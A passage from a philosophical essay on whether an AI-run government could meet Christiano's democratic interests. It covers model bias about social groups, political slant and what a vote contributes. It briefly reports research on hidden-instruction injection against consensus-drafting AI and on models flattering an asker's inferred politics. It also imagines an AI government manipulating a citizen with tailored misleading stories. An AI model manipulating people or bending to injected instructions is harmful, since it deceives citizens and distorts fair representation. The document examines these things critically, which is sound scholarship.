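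The twins were more accepting of algorithms in hiring than the people they represented, and found targeted online advertising less intrusive. An AI government that relied on predictions like these instead of consulting people could overestimate how content they were to live under it.

An AI that perfectly predicted what people say could still be wrong about what is in their interest. B's members might misjudge their own losses, or exaggerate them to get a larger payment, an incentive that participants in attitude surveys don't have. People might also write their submissions to manipulate the system. For a thesis, Gudiño-Rosero simulated attacks in which participants hide instructions in their opinions so that an AI drafting a consensus statement favours their side. Gudiño-Rosero also tested defences against these attacks. If such attacks worked on a government, people skilled at them would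 get more than their share of its attention.

Human councils also have to deal with exaggeration, and an AI system could check many more accounts against what people actually do than a council could. Nothing here suggests that a better model with better data couldn't identify people's interests. A model's errors about a whole group are more worrying because they do not cancel out.

### Misreading a whole group

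An AI system has no life of its own to generalize from, but it learns from text written by people who generalize from theirs. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) studied how this affects the way models portray social groups. They told four models from 2023 to answer questions as members of 16 groups, such as women, Black men or people with impaired vision. They also collected answers from 3,200 human participants, who included members of each group and outsiders imitating them.

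For several groups, the models sounded more like the outsiders. They did so in 18 of 24 comparisons on a question about what life is like for people with impaired vision. When asked for such a person's views on immigration, one model began by saying that it might "not be able to visually observe the nuances" of the border, as if a blind person would mainly talk about being unable to see it.

Wang and colleagues trace this to how developers train the models. Online text rarely identifies its author's social group, and text that mentions a group may well be written by an outsider. Training also rewards a model for producing the most likely words, which makes it understate the differences within a group.

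A model can therefore pick up the first of Christiano's biases from its training text. If townspeople wrote most of what that text says about common land, a model may start out seeing the land as a pleasant, replaceable amenity. But these were old models that knew only the person's group label. A system that had interviewed B's members would have their own words to draw on.

Newer models still make large errors about groups when they have only a short profile of each person. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Llama model predict how survey respondents had voted in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 American presidential elections. Each profile gave the person's race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. The three surveys had 3,793, 1,978 and 5,141 usable respondents.

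For 2020, both models predicted about 85 percent of individual votes correctly, and Claude's estimate of the overall Democratic share was off by 3.1 points and Llama's by 1.4. The errors for particular groups were much larger. Claude underestimated the Democratic share among men by 8.5 to 10.6 points in all three elections. It overestimated the share among women, which made its predicted gap between men and women about three times as wide as the real one.

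A model can be highly accurate and still make errors like these if most of its mistakes go the same way. Suppose it predicts the votes of 100 men and gets 85 right. If it mistakes 13 Democratic voters for Republicans and 2 Republican voters for Democrats, its Democratic share for men is 11 percentage points too low. An opposite error among women would bring the overall total close to the truth.

Qi and colleagues could not correct the bias by repeating the question, because Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99 percent of voters. Telling it not to under-represent the preferences of the voter's racial or ethnic community made its predictions worse. For 2020, its error for Native American voters rose from 12.4 to 25.8 points, though this estimate is rough because there were only 89 such voters.

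Hiding demographic details reduced some errors and increased others. Leaving education out of the profiles cut Claude's largest error for an educational group by 64 percent, but leaving out race moved its estimate of the Democratic share among Black voters from nearly correct to 18.5 points too low.

Richer information seems to be a better remedy. In the study by Park and colleagues, simulations based only on demographics exaggerated how closely people's attitudes follow their political ideology. Adding interviews and surveys closed 60 percent of the gap between the simulations and the real participants, and roughly halved seven of the eight distortions measured. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, a November 2026 study, reports that its model got the direction of differences between groups right in 84.3 percent of cases, slightly more often than the comparison methods.

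Better models could therefore plausibly remove most measurement errors. That matters even in the test case, where the AI-run government's policies are at least as good as a democracy's, because a system can meet that standard overall and still misjudge particular groups. Claude, for example, came close to the national result but misjudged men.

### Who decides what counts as a loss?

A system that could predict exactly how the bypass would affect everyone would still need a way to weigh the effects, such as how much a burial ground matters compared with a night's sleep. People would have to specify this or train the system on examples that imply an answer, and they may generalize from their own lives too.

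Suppose the officials who write the objective think that land is worth its market rent, and so put the loss of the grazing land at 3 instead of 6. The system measures the rent perfectly, adds 4 for the noise, and sets compensation at 13. B's members then gain 3, while A's members gain 6. The system has followed its instructions without error, but it has reproduced a townsman's mistake about the land, and a more capable system would only do so more reliably.

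Research shows that the political slant of existing models depends heavily on their instructions. For *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), Stray, Yang and colleagues asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers to questions on 20 divisive issues, such as abortion and gun control, without knowing which model had written them. With minimal instructions, the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama models all wrote answers that people on the liberal side of an issue liked better than people on the conservative side did. Grok's answers showed almost no lean on average, though they leaned liberal on some issues and conservative on others.

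The lean was largest for GPT, whose answers scored 0.72 with liberals and 0.60 with conservatives on a scale from 0 to 1. When Stray and colleagues told the same model to write a short paragraph for each side, the gap almost disappeared, with scores of 0.69 and 0.68. GPT also argued the conservative side when they told it to, so whoever instructs the model can ask for a slant as easily as for balance.

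Researchers disagree about whether models have an underlying political position. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) suggests that the leftward lean in earlier studies may be an artifact of tests that force a model to pick an answer. The model it examined wrote balanced text in response to all 84 prompts. But *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) examined the arguments eight models raise in open-ended answers, and placed all eight on the economic left and the socially liberal side.

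The forced choice is the more relevant test for a government, because a legislator has to set compensation at 11, 16 or some other figure and can't just present each side as a commentator can. Asking a model for balance does not determine that figure unless somebody says what would count as balanced. A model that writes even-handedly about taxation may therefore still be biased when it has to set the rate.

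Perhaps the system could learn its objective from the public instead. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 used people's opinions to write a short list of statements meant to represent them all. Afterwards, 84 percent of participants said the statement assigned to them captured their view of abortion policy "excellently" or "exceptionally". But the researchers had to choose what would count as representing people fairly, and the statements would still conflict on questions of law.

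Lazar and Manuali also point out that the biases of many human officials are likely to partly cancel out, while those of one model recur wherever a government uses it. They are writing about models that summarize public consultations, but the point is stronger for a model that makes the decisions. In the bypass vote, B's misjudgments at least work against A's. If a few dozen people write the model's objective, there might be nobody from B among them.

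A very capable system might detect that its objective undervalued the land and correct the objective. Christiano can't rule this out, since he thinks some answers about justice are better than others. But the system would need a standard for judging its objective, and its makers would have shaped that standard too. Citizens who objected to the new weights would have no agreed way to tell an improvement from a malfunction.

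### When the system has misread someone

Suppose a member of B learns that her family will get 13. She thinks, correctly, that the system has misunderstood what the land means to her. Under the consulting version, she can say so and the system will review her case.

However, the system that misjudged her loss will also judge her complaint. An interview may draw out new information that changes the result, but explaining again is unlikely to help if the fault is in how the system weighs what she tells it. Lazar and Manuali cite evidence that models summarizing large amounts of text capture common points well but tend to lose rare, important ones. A government using such a model could miss a warning from the few people a policy would seriously harm.

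A second AI system could hear appeals, but it might share the first one's mistakes. Claude and Llama come from different companies, yet both overestimated the Democratic share among Native American voters in 2020 by nearly 14 points and underestimated it among men in every election that Qi and colleagues studied. If citizens sat on the appeal body and could overrule the system, some people would have a veto, and the government would no longer be AI-run in the sense used here.

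A citizen interviewed by an AI government would also learn little from the interview about how the system was going to decide. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) asked six models political survey questions and varied only what the asker said about themselves. On 500 questions that divide the American parties, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 70 to 77 percent of the time. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, this fell to between 14 and 43 percent. Models that behaved this way as interviewers could leave a conservative farmer and a progressive teacher each believing that the government shared their views.

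With a vote, she could help replace the official who misread her instead of having to convince them, or she could join a coalition with those of A's voters who care most about schools. If the system consults her but gives her no control, she can only try to persuade it, and that has already failed.

One vote seldom changes anything, so voting matters most when many people have the same complaint, as they tend to when a government makes errors about groups. If a government misjudged men or people without a college education as consistently as Claude did, tens of millions of voters would share a grievance, and some candidate would probably take it up.

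Small groups, such as the Native Americans who made up less than 2 percent of the 2020 respondents, gain much less from this because they can easily become persistent minorities. A system that interviewed each member might well do more to correct other people's misjudgments than their votes would.

An AI system with a good objective would not need the incentive that votes give human officials, because it would have no career or comforts of its own to put first. It could still make mistakes without recognizing them. Better models would make fewer of these mistakes, but people could not override the rest without a change in who holds power.

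How much this matters depends on how often voters would make good use of the power to override. A's 60 members can also vote to keep compensation at 11 after a careful official has proposed 16. Suppose an AI system misjudges 5 percent of cases by 3 units each and its errors are never corrected, while an electorate misjudges 30 percent by 5 units each and later corrects half of those errors. The average uncorrected loss per case is 0.15 units under the AI system (0.05 × 3) and 0.75 under the electorate (0.30 × 5 × 0.5). If those were the real figures, someone who cared only about protection from bias would do better without a vote.

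Nobody has the real figures, and anyone who tried to calculate them would first have to decide what the grazing land was worth. Audits could give citizens some evidence about errors that everyone recognizes as errors, such as a wrong forecast of traffic noise. They would be less help to the woman who received 13, because she would still have to work out whether the system had misread her, its makers had undervalued common land, or she was overstating her own loss.

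## What is it to be at home in a shared world, and could an AI-run government provide it?

Suppose the system corrects its mistake and pays the woman from group B the full 16. She may still feel like a stranger in the valley, because someone else rearranged it for reasons she does not share. Christiano's interest in being at home in the world concerns this kind of loss. The idea of a social home is much older than his argument, and the philosophers who developed it did not always connect it with voting.

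### Hegel's home and Walzer's hotel

The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel (1770–1831) thought that the modern family, civil society and state made up a home for their members. By civil society he meant roughly the economy, with its trades and associations. According to Hardimon's *Individuality and social membership* (2009), his reason was that these institutions let people realize themselves both as individuals and as members of society.

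Many of Hegel's contemporaries still felt alienated from this world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alienation* defines alienation as a problematic separation between a self and something it properly belongs together with. An architect is alienated if she stops caring about the buildings she used to love designing, but not if she doesn't care about the constitutional ties between New Zealand and the island of Niue. *The project of reconciliation* (1992) describes Hegel's remedy as a philosophical theory that would show people the true nature of their society, so that those who understood it would come to be at home there.

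This remedy doesn't involve a vote, and Hegel opposed equal individual voting for parliament. In his *Philosophy of Right*, a hereditary monarch makes the final decisions and officials qualify by proving their ability. Citizens are attached to the state because it maintains their own spheres of interest. They send deputies to the legislature through their associations and communities, because Hegel did not want society "dispersed into atomic units" for an election (quoted in Marx's *Critique of Hegel's Philosophy of Right*, 1843). He also thought one vote among many thousands was practically insignificant.

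An AI-run government could therefore offer much of what Hegel thought a home required, including competent administration and protection for people's associations. But Hegel's state also gave its citizens things to do. Any citizen who proved able had a chance of entering the civil service. Trades and towns managed their own affairs, and Hegel accepted that they often did so clumsily. An AI-run government could let trades and towns keep managing their own affairs, but nobody could rise to a post in which they helped make the law.

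In *Interpretation and Social Criticism* (1985), the American political theorist Michael Walzer contrasts a home with a hotel. He imagines travellers from different cultures who meet in a neutral place and have to agree on how to live together there. To keep any of them from insisting on their own customs, he supposes that they have forgotten those customs and even their languages. If they were asked to design rooms that any of them might live in, they would come up with something like a Hilton in which every room is the same. This might suit them well while they were away, but Walzer sees no reason why they should have to live by the same design after they went home.

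An existing morality, by contrast, has "a lived-in quality, like a home occupied by a single family" for generations. It has unplanned additions and is full of objects that hold memories. Walzer is criticizing philosophers who try to invent a morality from behind a veil of ignorance, and he admits that the story is a caricature. He is not discussing unelected government, but his comparison can be extended to it. An AI-run government might resemble an excellent hotel, where the staff answer every complaint but the guests have no part in running it.

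The comparison supports voting less than it first appears to. An old family house feels like home to someone born into it largely because it is familiar, even though they did not build it or choose most of the furniture. An AI system could preserve that familiarity by changing the law slowly and leaving customs alone, while an elected government might discard both. Walzer also notes that refugees and stateless people badly need hotels. They usually want a new home in the end, but people whom a democracy has always treated as outsiders might reasonably prefer a good hotel to somebody else's house.

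Walzer's objection to letting a rational and benevolent despot design the moral world for everyone also counts against an AI legislator. He argues that this would settle the just distribution of power before the design began. However good the despot's rules were, the people living under them would have had no chance to consider whether one party should hold all the power.

### Why Christiano gives the interest only modest weight

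A society whose members disagree cannot make all of them feel completely at home. How much others owe someone also cannot depend on how uncomfortable she is, because some people are comfortable only when they are above their neighbours. Christiano therefore gives this interest modest weight and ties it to a world of equals, so the dispossessed aristocrat has no claim.

Liberal rights raise the same problem in a milder form. When a new religious group builds a temple, some of its neighbours may feel less at home than they did. Christiano counts this as a real loss. Ten explains that Christiano thinks the same rights do much to remedy it, since people who want like-minded company can form their own associations and limit their exposure to practices they dislike. Christiano also compares interests one person at a time. One worshipper's interest in freedom of conscience outweighs one neighbour's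 interest in familiar surroundings, however many such neighbours there are.

These limits keep the interest from justifying intolerance, but they also make it a weaker reason to give people a vote. If a person can claim only a fair share of whatever sense of home is available to equals, we need to know what that share includes and whether a government could provide it without giving her a say.

### Three things "at home" could mean

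Suppose a country is deciding whether shops may open on the weekly day of rest. Ruth, who keeps the day for religious reasons, thinks they should stay closed. The outcome could let her be at home in the shared world in at least three ways.

- **Match:** the law agrees with her judgment, so the shops stay closed.
- **Understanding:** the shops may open, but she can see why, and she can see how her own way of life fits into a country with that rule.
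- **Authorship:** she can see her own part in shaping the rule, whichever way it went.

Christiano's argument contains traces of all of them. In Ten's summary, people who must accept official beliefs can't shape the world to fit their own interests and perspectives, or form a conception of it that they find intelligible. The first complaint combines authorship with match, and the second is about understanding.

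Niko Kolodny reads this as a "correspondence interest", an interest in having the law match one's views. Ruth can satisfy it without influencing anything. If an AI system closes the shops after studying the country's customs, the law matches her views as fully as if she had won a referendum.

Kolodny then asks why other people should have to satisfy this interest for her. If what matters is that the law and her judgment agree, she could make them agree by changing her judgment. The shopkeepers would lose nothing if she did, whereas changing the law might lose them a seventh of their trading days.

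Ruth has a partial answer. She can't give up a belief because it is inconvenient, as she might give up an expensive hobby. She thinks it is right for the shops to close, and she would need a reason to think otherwise. But the shopkeepers can say the same about their belief. That she can't change her mind at will explains why the mismatch is hard on her, but it doesn't show that others should remove it. Kolodny's question weakens the case for match the most, because a person could achieve a match by revising her views to fit the law, but she would gain no better understanding of her society and no part in making it.

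### A minority that always loses

Match also has an awkward consequence for democracy. Suppose a society of 100 people is split into blocs of 70 and 30 that disagree on ten equally important issues, and everyone votes with their bloc. Under majority rule, the larger bloc gets its way on all ten. An AI-run government could instead divide the decisions in proportion to the blocs' sizes. The table also shows the result if that government gave each bloc half.

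| How the ten issues are decided | Matches for each of the 70 | Matches for each of the 30 | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 10 | 0 | 7.0 |
| An AI system sharing in proportion | 7 | 3 | 5.8 |
| An AI system sharing equally | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

Majority rule produces the most matches overall. With ten issues and a minority that is a share *p* of the population, it produces an average of 10*p*(1 − 2*p*) more matches per person than proportional sharing, or 1.2 more when *p* is 0.3. But under the principle of equal advancement, Christiano cannot defend the 10–0 result by pointing to the higher average. The inequality also does not give everyone more matches, since the minority gets none. If being at home means living under laws that match one's judgment, the AI system does better than majority rule.

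Christiano takes persistent minorities seriously. Ten explains that he separates what he calls the pure problem of persistent minorities from majority tyranny, in which the majority violates the minority's rights. In the pure case, the majority respects those rights and makes considered judgments about justice, but always from its own perspective. Indigenous peoples in some countries are his clearest examples. Most democracies avoid the problem when interests cut across one another, so that people who lose on schools can win on transport with different allies. The problem appears when religion, ethnicity and economic position all divide the population along the same line.

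Christiano concludes that equal votes, liberal rights and an economic minimum are not enough in such a society. He adds a minimum outcome standard, under which a group suffers injustice if its interests fall below some threshold. This standard limits the democratic assembly's authority.

Ten finds this hard to fit with the rest of the theory. The 30 have the same votes and liberties as the 70, so in that respect the society treats them publicly as equals. They lose because of how interests cluster, perhaps by accident. Ten also asks why, if bad outcomes can undermine an assembly's authority over a persistent minority, they shouldn't undermine its authority over other badly treated groups, such as migrants or prisoners serving excessive sentences.

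The interest in being at home may help explain why Christiano makes the addition. Members of the minority have an equal say but still live with laws and institutions that other people designed to suit different lives. An equal say is therefore not enough to make people at home. What the minority lacks is closer to a match between those institutions and their own lives than to votes.

Democracies can do better than 10–0 by giving a minority control over its own schools or a guaranteed share of government posts. They could even decide each issue by drawing one ballot at random. The minority would then win three issues in ten on average, and everyone would have an equal chance of deciding. More generally, Ten argues that several different procedures may embody public equality, and that a society should choose among them by how well they prevent grave injustice.

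So the proportional result is possible without an AI system, but it usually requires the majority's consent, which a bloc that wins everything has little reason to give. An AI-run government could impose the arrangement without that consent. It could also consider how much each issue matters to each side, so that the minority's three successes include the language of its schools rather than the colour of the postboxes. To do this, it would have to know what people think, either by asking them or by predicting their views.

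### Changing people to fit the law

An AI system could go further and produce ten matches for everybody by deciding all ten issues as it thought best, then influencing people's opinions until they agreed. Ruth's views would change, as Kolodny suggests they might, but the system would have changed them instead of Ruth revising them herself.

Christiano's *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy* (2022) examines influence of this kind in a different setting, where algorithms target political messages at voters, usually on behalf of people who can afford to pay for them. He offers a sufficient condition for wrongful manipulation. One party, A, leads another, B, to a belief or action through a flaw in B's reasoning, knowing that this works because B is unaware of the flaw or can't correct it. Their purposes also conflict, in that without the flaw B would have believed or done something A does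 not want. The flaw might be a false premise, a hasty inference, or fear that interferes with thinking.

Suppose the system is steering Ruth toward accepting open shops. It has learned from her interviews that she worries about her son's job, so it sends her misleading stories about towns that lost their shops after keeping the day of rest, adjusting each story to her reaction to the last. Christiano calls such continually updated influence hypernudging. He does not think it is always manipulative, since a navigation app does much the same when it recalculates a route after a wrong turn. But the app helps the driver get where she wants to go, while the system leads Ruth to a view she would not have accepted if she had known the stories were misleading.

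After a year, Ruth supports open shops and the law matches her judgment. It seems wrong to say that she is now more at home than before, even though a strict reading of "match" implies it. Christiano's account of the harm helps explain why. Manipulation undermines a person's ability to think her way to a conclusion that can be justified to her, and it replaces her aims or beliefs with someone else's. Ruth's agreement with the law therefore shows how effective the system's manipulation was, but not whether the country has room for a life like hers.

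Christiano defines well-being as the happy exercise of a person's authority in the realm of value. Ruth exercises that authority poorly when she is misled into approving of the law, even if she is cheerful about it. His definition therefore also supports the conclusion that a match between the law and people's judgments is worth something only if they reached those judgments through their own reasoning.

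Christiano accepts some manipulation for a person's own good. A pension scheme that enrols workers unless they opt out takes advantage of their inertia, but most would choose the pension if they had time to think about it. Christiano accepts such manipulation only if the manipulator is closely attuned to the person's interests, the method is simple and noninvasive, and the person is likely to act irrationally or imprudently, "but not for moral reasons". Ruth's opinion about the day of rest is a moral one, so this exception would not cover the system's campaign even if it made her happier.

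A scrupulous system would avoid misleading stories and give Ruth good arguments. If those convinced her, Christiano's condition for manipulation would not be met, and he would have no general reason to object, since he wants citizens to learn from one another through discussion. In the consulting version, she could also change the system's mind. But the exchange would still be unequal, because the shops would open if neither persuaded the other.

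Adaptation is a harder problem, because it can happen without anyone intending it. People often stop wanting what they can't have. Ruth's grandchildren, growing up under an AI-run government, might find voting on shop hours as odd as voting on the weather, even though nobody had deceived them. We can't dismiss their contentment merely because their circumstances produced it, since people who grow up in democracies come to value elections in much the same way. Walzer thinks an existing morality has authority over us partly because it made us the moral beings we are.

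Christiano's condition suggests a test, which is to ask what the grandchildren would think if they had plenty of time and reasoned without mistakes. They would need to know how other societies had governed themselves and what people had valued about it. An AI-run government that respected free expression would let them find out. They might or might not then want a vote, and it would beg the question to assume that they could be sincere only if they wanted one.

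### Understanding a government one cannot influence

Understanding is the meaning closest to Hegel's, and an AI-run government might be good at providing it. Few citizens of a democracy could explain their own tax code. An AI system could explain any law to anyone, as often as they liked and in terms of their own circumstances. It could tell Ruth why the shops may open, what protects workers who refuse to work that day, and what drawbacks the other options would have had.

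But she would need the true reasons. Democratic legislators often vote for the same law for different reasons, so it has no single rationale, but she can at least read their speeches and find out who gave money to whom. An AI system could produce a fluent justification that had little to do with how it reached its decision. If the explanations also varied with the listener, two neighbours might each understand the law in their own terms and still hold incompatible accounts of it, which would be a poor basis for a shared world.

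Having a say may also affect whether people try to understand. In the model that Christiano takes from the economist Anthony Downs, a person gathers information until learning a little more is no longer worth it. People pick up much of what they know about politics without extra effort, while doing something else. Christiano imagines a society in which employers learn about law and politics because their work requires it, and then talk to one another. Their employees follow orders at work, so they learn little there about how politics connects with their interests. He cites studies that found union members were better informed about economic and workplace issues than other people in the same jobs.

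If he is right, people come to understand institutions partly by having some power in them. Under an AI-run government, everybody would be in the same position with respect to the law as those employees. Campaigners, party members and local councillors would no longer pick up political knowledge and pass it on to their friends.

Explanations that are easy to get might make up for some of this, because people could inform themselves with less effort. The benefit of a single vote was also never large, which is why Downs expected most voters to know little. People might still learn about laws that affected them, as they learn about medicines their doctors prescribe. So it seems possible to understand an AI-run government well enough to feel at home under it, though this would probably take more effort from the government and less from citizens than in a lively democracy.

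Understanding also falls short as an account of the interest in being at home. A servant may know how a great house works, and why her room is in the attic, without thinking of the house as hers. Christiano limits the interest to a world of equals, which rules out the worst cases. But if a person can understand her society completely and still be an outsider in it, being at home must involve more than understanding.

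### Having a hand in it

Authorship may supply what is missing. People often feel at home in places they have worked on, such as a garden they planted or a club they helped start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar idea in the traditions of Hegel and Marx, that people make the natural world less alien to them by changing it through work. In Kolodny's terms, the interest in authorship is an influence interest, because Ruth can't have helped shape a rule if nothing she thought or did affected it.

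The same entry discusses fetishism, a form of alienation in which people's own creations escape their control and come to dominate them. Marx saw capital this way, and compared bourgeois society to a sorcerer who has lost control of the powers he summoned. An AI system that makes the law, and that no person can remove, comes very close to this description. But under the definition, it would be alienating only if the separation is a problem, which requires that people and the making of their laws belong together. Someone who believes they do will see alienation here, while someone who sees lawmaking as a service, like water supply, will not. We can't settle that disagreement using the concept of alienation alone.

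Elections also don't reliably give citizens authorship of the law. In a country of 50 million voters, Ruth can rarely point to anything in the law that her vote put there, and the 30 people in the persistent minority can point to nothing. A citizen who is active in a campaign or party branch can more easily recognize her own part. Hegel may have been right that associations matter more for this purpose than single votes, but many citizens never join one.

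People also shape their shared world in many ways without legislation. They change the language, start businesses, build temples, and decide how to celebrate weddings and bury the dead. Most of the furniture in Walzer's house got there this way. An AI-run government that respected liberal rights would leave all of this to them.

The consulting version would also let people influence the law directly. Suppose the woman from group B tells the system about the graves at the edge of the grazing land, and it moves the bypass 200 metres to spare them. She can walk along the road and see the difference she made. Few voters get such clear evidence of their influence. The non-consulting version offers much less, because the system might respond to how she lives but never to anything she says.

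Under an AI-run government, a citizen's influence depends on whether the system keeps responding to her views. She is like a tenant whose kind landlord lets her choose the colour of every wall. The flat may feel like home for decades, and she has shaped it, but she has no say over whether the landlord goes on agreeing. A majority can also refuse a voter every time, but the voter has the same small share of the power to refuse as everyone else.

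This difference matters, but it is no longer clearly about being at home. The tenant has helped shape her surroundings, and they make sense to her. If she still has a complaint, it is that someone ranks above her, which fits better under the interest in being recognized as an equal. So far as being at home means seeing one's own part in things, consultation without control could provide much of it, and could give a persistent minority more of it than equal votes do.

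### Do people value a say apart from its results?

Christiano's claim is about what is good for people, so it would help to know whether having a say makes them better off when the results stay the same. Economists call this benefit procedural utility, the well-being people get from how a group decides rather than from what it decides.

Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer studied Switzerland, where the 26 cantons differ in how easily citizens can call referendums and propose laws. In *Happiness, Economy and Institutions* (2000), they interviewed more than 6,000 residents and found that people reported being more satisfied with their lives in cantons where these rights were stronger. Better policies in those cantons might explain the difference, so *Beyond Outcomes* (2005) compared Swiss citizens with foreign residents, who live under the same cantonal policies but generally can't vote on them. The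 gain in satisfaction was smaller for foreigners, which Frey and Stutzer attributed to their lacking the right to take part.

The comparison is clever but fragile, since cantonal policies may serve citizens better than foreigners because citizens can vote. Language is also a problem because the French- and Italian-speaking cantons tend to have weaker direct-democratic rights, and people in different language communities may describe their happiness differently. Dorn, Fischer and colleagues used newer Swiss data in *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited* (2008) and found no robust relationship between direct democracy and life satisfaction.

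An experiment in Indonesia avoids some of these difficulties. In *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (2010), Benjamin Olken randomly assigned 49 villages to choose local development projects either by direct vote or at a meeting of representatives. The method affected which projects the villages chose much less than it affected how people felt about them. Villagers who had voted directly were far more satisfied and thought the projects would benefit them more.

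Olken's result is good evidence that people can value a process apart from what it produces. But the study compared two ways of having a say and did not include villages where nobody had one. It also does not show which interest the vote served. The villagers may have felt more at home in a village they had helped to shape, more respected, or more confident that the leaders had not rigged the choice.

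Surveys are mixed on how people would feel about losing their say to AI. In 2021, researchers at IE University in Spain asked people in 11 countries, including China and the United States, whether they would support giving some parliamentary seats to an AI system. Among the Europeans, 51 percent said they would. Majorities in Spain and Italy were in favour, while most British respondents were against.

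Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich studied views of a more complete handover to AI in *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (2020). They gave 572 people descriptions of European Union decisions made by politicians alone, by an AI system alone, or by the two together. Participants thought decisions by politicians alone were the most democratic. They rated the process and results of joint decisions about as highly as those of politicians alone, but tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate.

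Both studies came before ChatGPT, and people who now use AI every day may answer differently. Many people also support unelected rule by humans. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey of 24 countries, a median of 77 percent called representative democracy a good way to govern, and 58 percent said the same of rule by experts instead of elected officials. Many people must have said yes to both. They probably want competent government and also want to be heard, but their answers don't show what they would give up for either.

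How much such attitudes show about this interest depends on what being at home means. If it means a match between a person's views and her society, her attitudes partly determine whether she is at home. Someone who thinks an AI system should make the law, and lives where one does, has a match on a fundamental question, and a neighbour who thinks the opposite does not. If being at home means understanding, attitudes are useful but indirect evidence, because a person may report that she understands a government that has misled her. If it means authorship, attitudes show less. Someone may not care that she has no part in shaping her society, but Christiano could reply that she still lacks something good, just as a person who has never had a close friend may lack something good without missing it.

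That reply can't work in every case, because people who lack what a fundamental interest protects are supposed to do badly at other things too. Christiano can explain away the contentment of people whom a government has deceived, or who have never heard of an alternative. But suppose generations of well-informed people, free to read and argue as they liked, lived under an AI-run government without feeling estranged from it, and did well in their work, friendships and faiths. It would then be hard to maintain that they lacked something fundamental to being at home. Nobody has observed such a society, and we can't learn what its members would say by surveying people who still have the vote.

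## Does being denied a vote deny that one is an equal, even when the ruler is an AI?

The tenant with the kind landlord has a flat that suits her and that she helped to shape, but she has no standing to insist on any of it. Christiano's third interest, in being recognized as an equal, concerns this kind of standing. In *The Constitution of Equality*, he argues that never taking an adult's judgment seriously means treating that person like a child or a madman. He also thinks that people shut out of decisions about the common world have reason to conclude that their interests count for less.

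Imagine an island town where only homeowners vote. Nadia, a nurse who has run the night ward for ten years, rents her flat. Renters get the same clinic, school places and ferry fares as homeowners, and she has no complaint about these. But the homeowners decide the town's affairs without her, and none of them needs to find out what she thinks. On Christiano's account the town wrongs her, even if she would have made all the same decisions herself.

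The homeowners treat her like a child by acting as if she couldn't judge such matters, which insults her abilities. This does not imply the conclusion about her interests, which is a separate insult about how much she matters to them. A mother who decides everything for a toddler may care about the toddler's interests more than her own.

### Treating, showing and affirming

Several things could count as recognizing Nadia as an equal, and a town can do some of them without the others. The town treats her as an equal if it gives her interests the same weight as everyone else's. It meets the requirement of weak publicity if she could find out, with reasonable effort, that it treats her this way. Her fellow citizens affirm her as an equal if they openly acknowledge that she has the same standing as they do.

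| What the homeowners do | Treat renters as equals? | Can renters see it? | Do fellow citizens affirm it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quietly share all benefits equally | Yes | No | No |
| Let an outside auditor publish the shares | Yes | Partly | No |
| Hold a yearly ceremony honouring renters, but spend most of the budget on their own streets | No | No | Only in words |
| Give renters equal votes | Yes, in how the town decides | Yes | Yes, according to Christiano |

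The auditor can compare waiting times at the clinic, but she can't show how a fair town would weigh a quieter harbour against more jobs, so she helps only partly.

In Kolodny's terms, equal treatment is a substantive interest, and Nadia could have it without influencing anything. Affirmation depends instead on what other people think of her and how they act towards her. Christiano treats affirmation as fundamental in his 2015 replies. He describes public equality as the way a society recognizes each person as an equal, and thinks citizens have a duty to affirm one another's equality.

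This makes his view a kind of relational equality, the idea that equality is about how people stand towards one another and not only what each of them has. Christiano derives the value of these relations from human well-being, whereas the rival accounts of Daniel Viehoff and Kolodny justify democracy directly as part of a relation among equals.

### What exactly is the insult?

Many people would say that the homeowners insult Nadia. In "Rule Over None", Kolodny asks what the insult is, why it is objectionable, and why democracy is the remedy. The answers depend on what the homeowners convey by leaving her out.

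The homeowners might convey that her interests matter less than theirs. That message is objectionable because it contradicts the principle that society should advance everyone's interests equally, but it is harder to explain why votes are the remedy. The homeowners can reply that they have never thought her interests matter less, and point to the clinic. Equal treatment seems to refute the message more convincingly than a vote would.

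Christiano can answer by appealing to bias. Homeowners who know they are prone to bias and still keep all the power accept a risk that falls only on renters. Nadia can reasonably infer that they mind mistakes at her expense less than mistakes at their own. Equal votes remove the grounds for that inference, but the clinic doesn't, because she can't check whether the homeowners have balanced everything else as fairly. This answer works only if the rulers have interests of their own to favour.

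The homeowners might instead convey that renters lack the moral capacity to take part, as the comparison with a child or a madman suggests. This is false of ordinary adults. It is also especially serious for Christiano, who bases people's worth on their authority in the realm of value. Denying that Nadia has this authority comes close to denying that she is fully a person.

The town already credits her with moral capacity in other ways. She can choose her religion, sign contracts and bring up children. If she stole drugs from the ward, the court would punish her as someone who knew better. This makes her exclusion harder to defend, rather than making the vote unnecessary, because the homeowners can't consistently hold her responsible for breaking the town's rules and also claim that she is unable to judge them. Giving her a vote would match what they already assume about her. But it wouldn't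 have to be an equal vote, since a town that gave renters one vote and homeowners two would no longer be treating anyone like a madman.

The mildest message is that homeowners are better judges of politics, perhaps because they have lived on the island longer and know more about its finances. This isn't obviously an insult. People constantly rank one another's judgment, and a town electing a treasurer is supposed to look for someone better at the job than most. Giving renters an equal vote would not remove the message either, since a homeowner could support equal votes while thinking that the renters vote foolishly.

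### Is it wrong to call someone a worse judge?

The philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, a system that gives more power to people with better political judgment. In *Judgments of Superiority*, an excerpt from his book *Against Democracy* (2016) posted on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, he argues that such a system does not wrong anyone merely by ranking people's judgment.

Brennan starts from Christiano's claim that someone who disobeys a democratic law treats himself "like a god or the others like children". Brennan acknowledges that Christiano is defending a duty to obey the law, not a right to vote. But if disobedience shows that much contempt for other people's judgment, refusing them a vote would seem to show even more.

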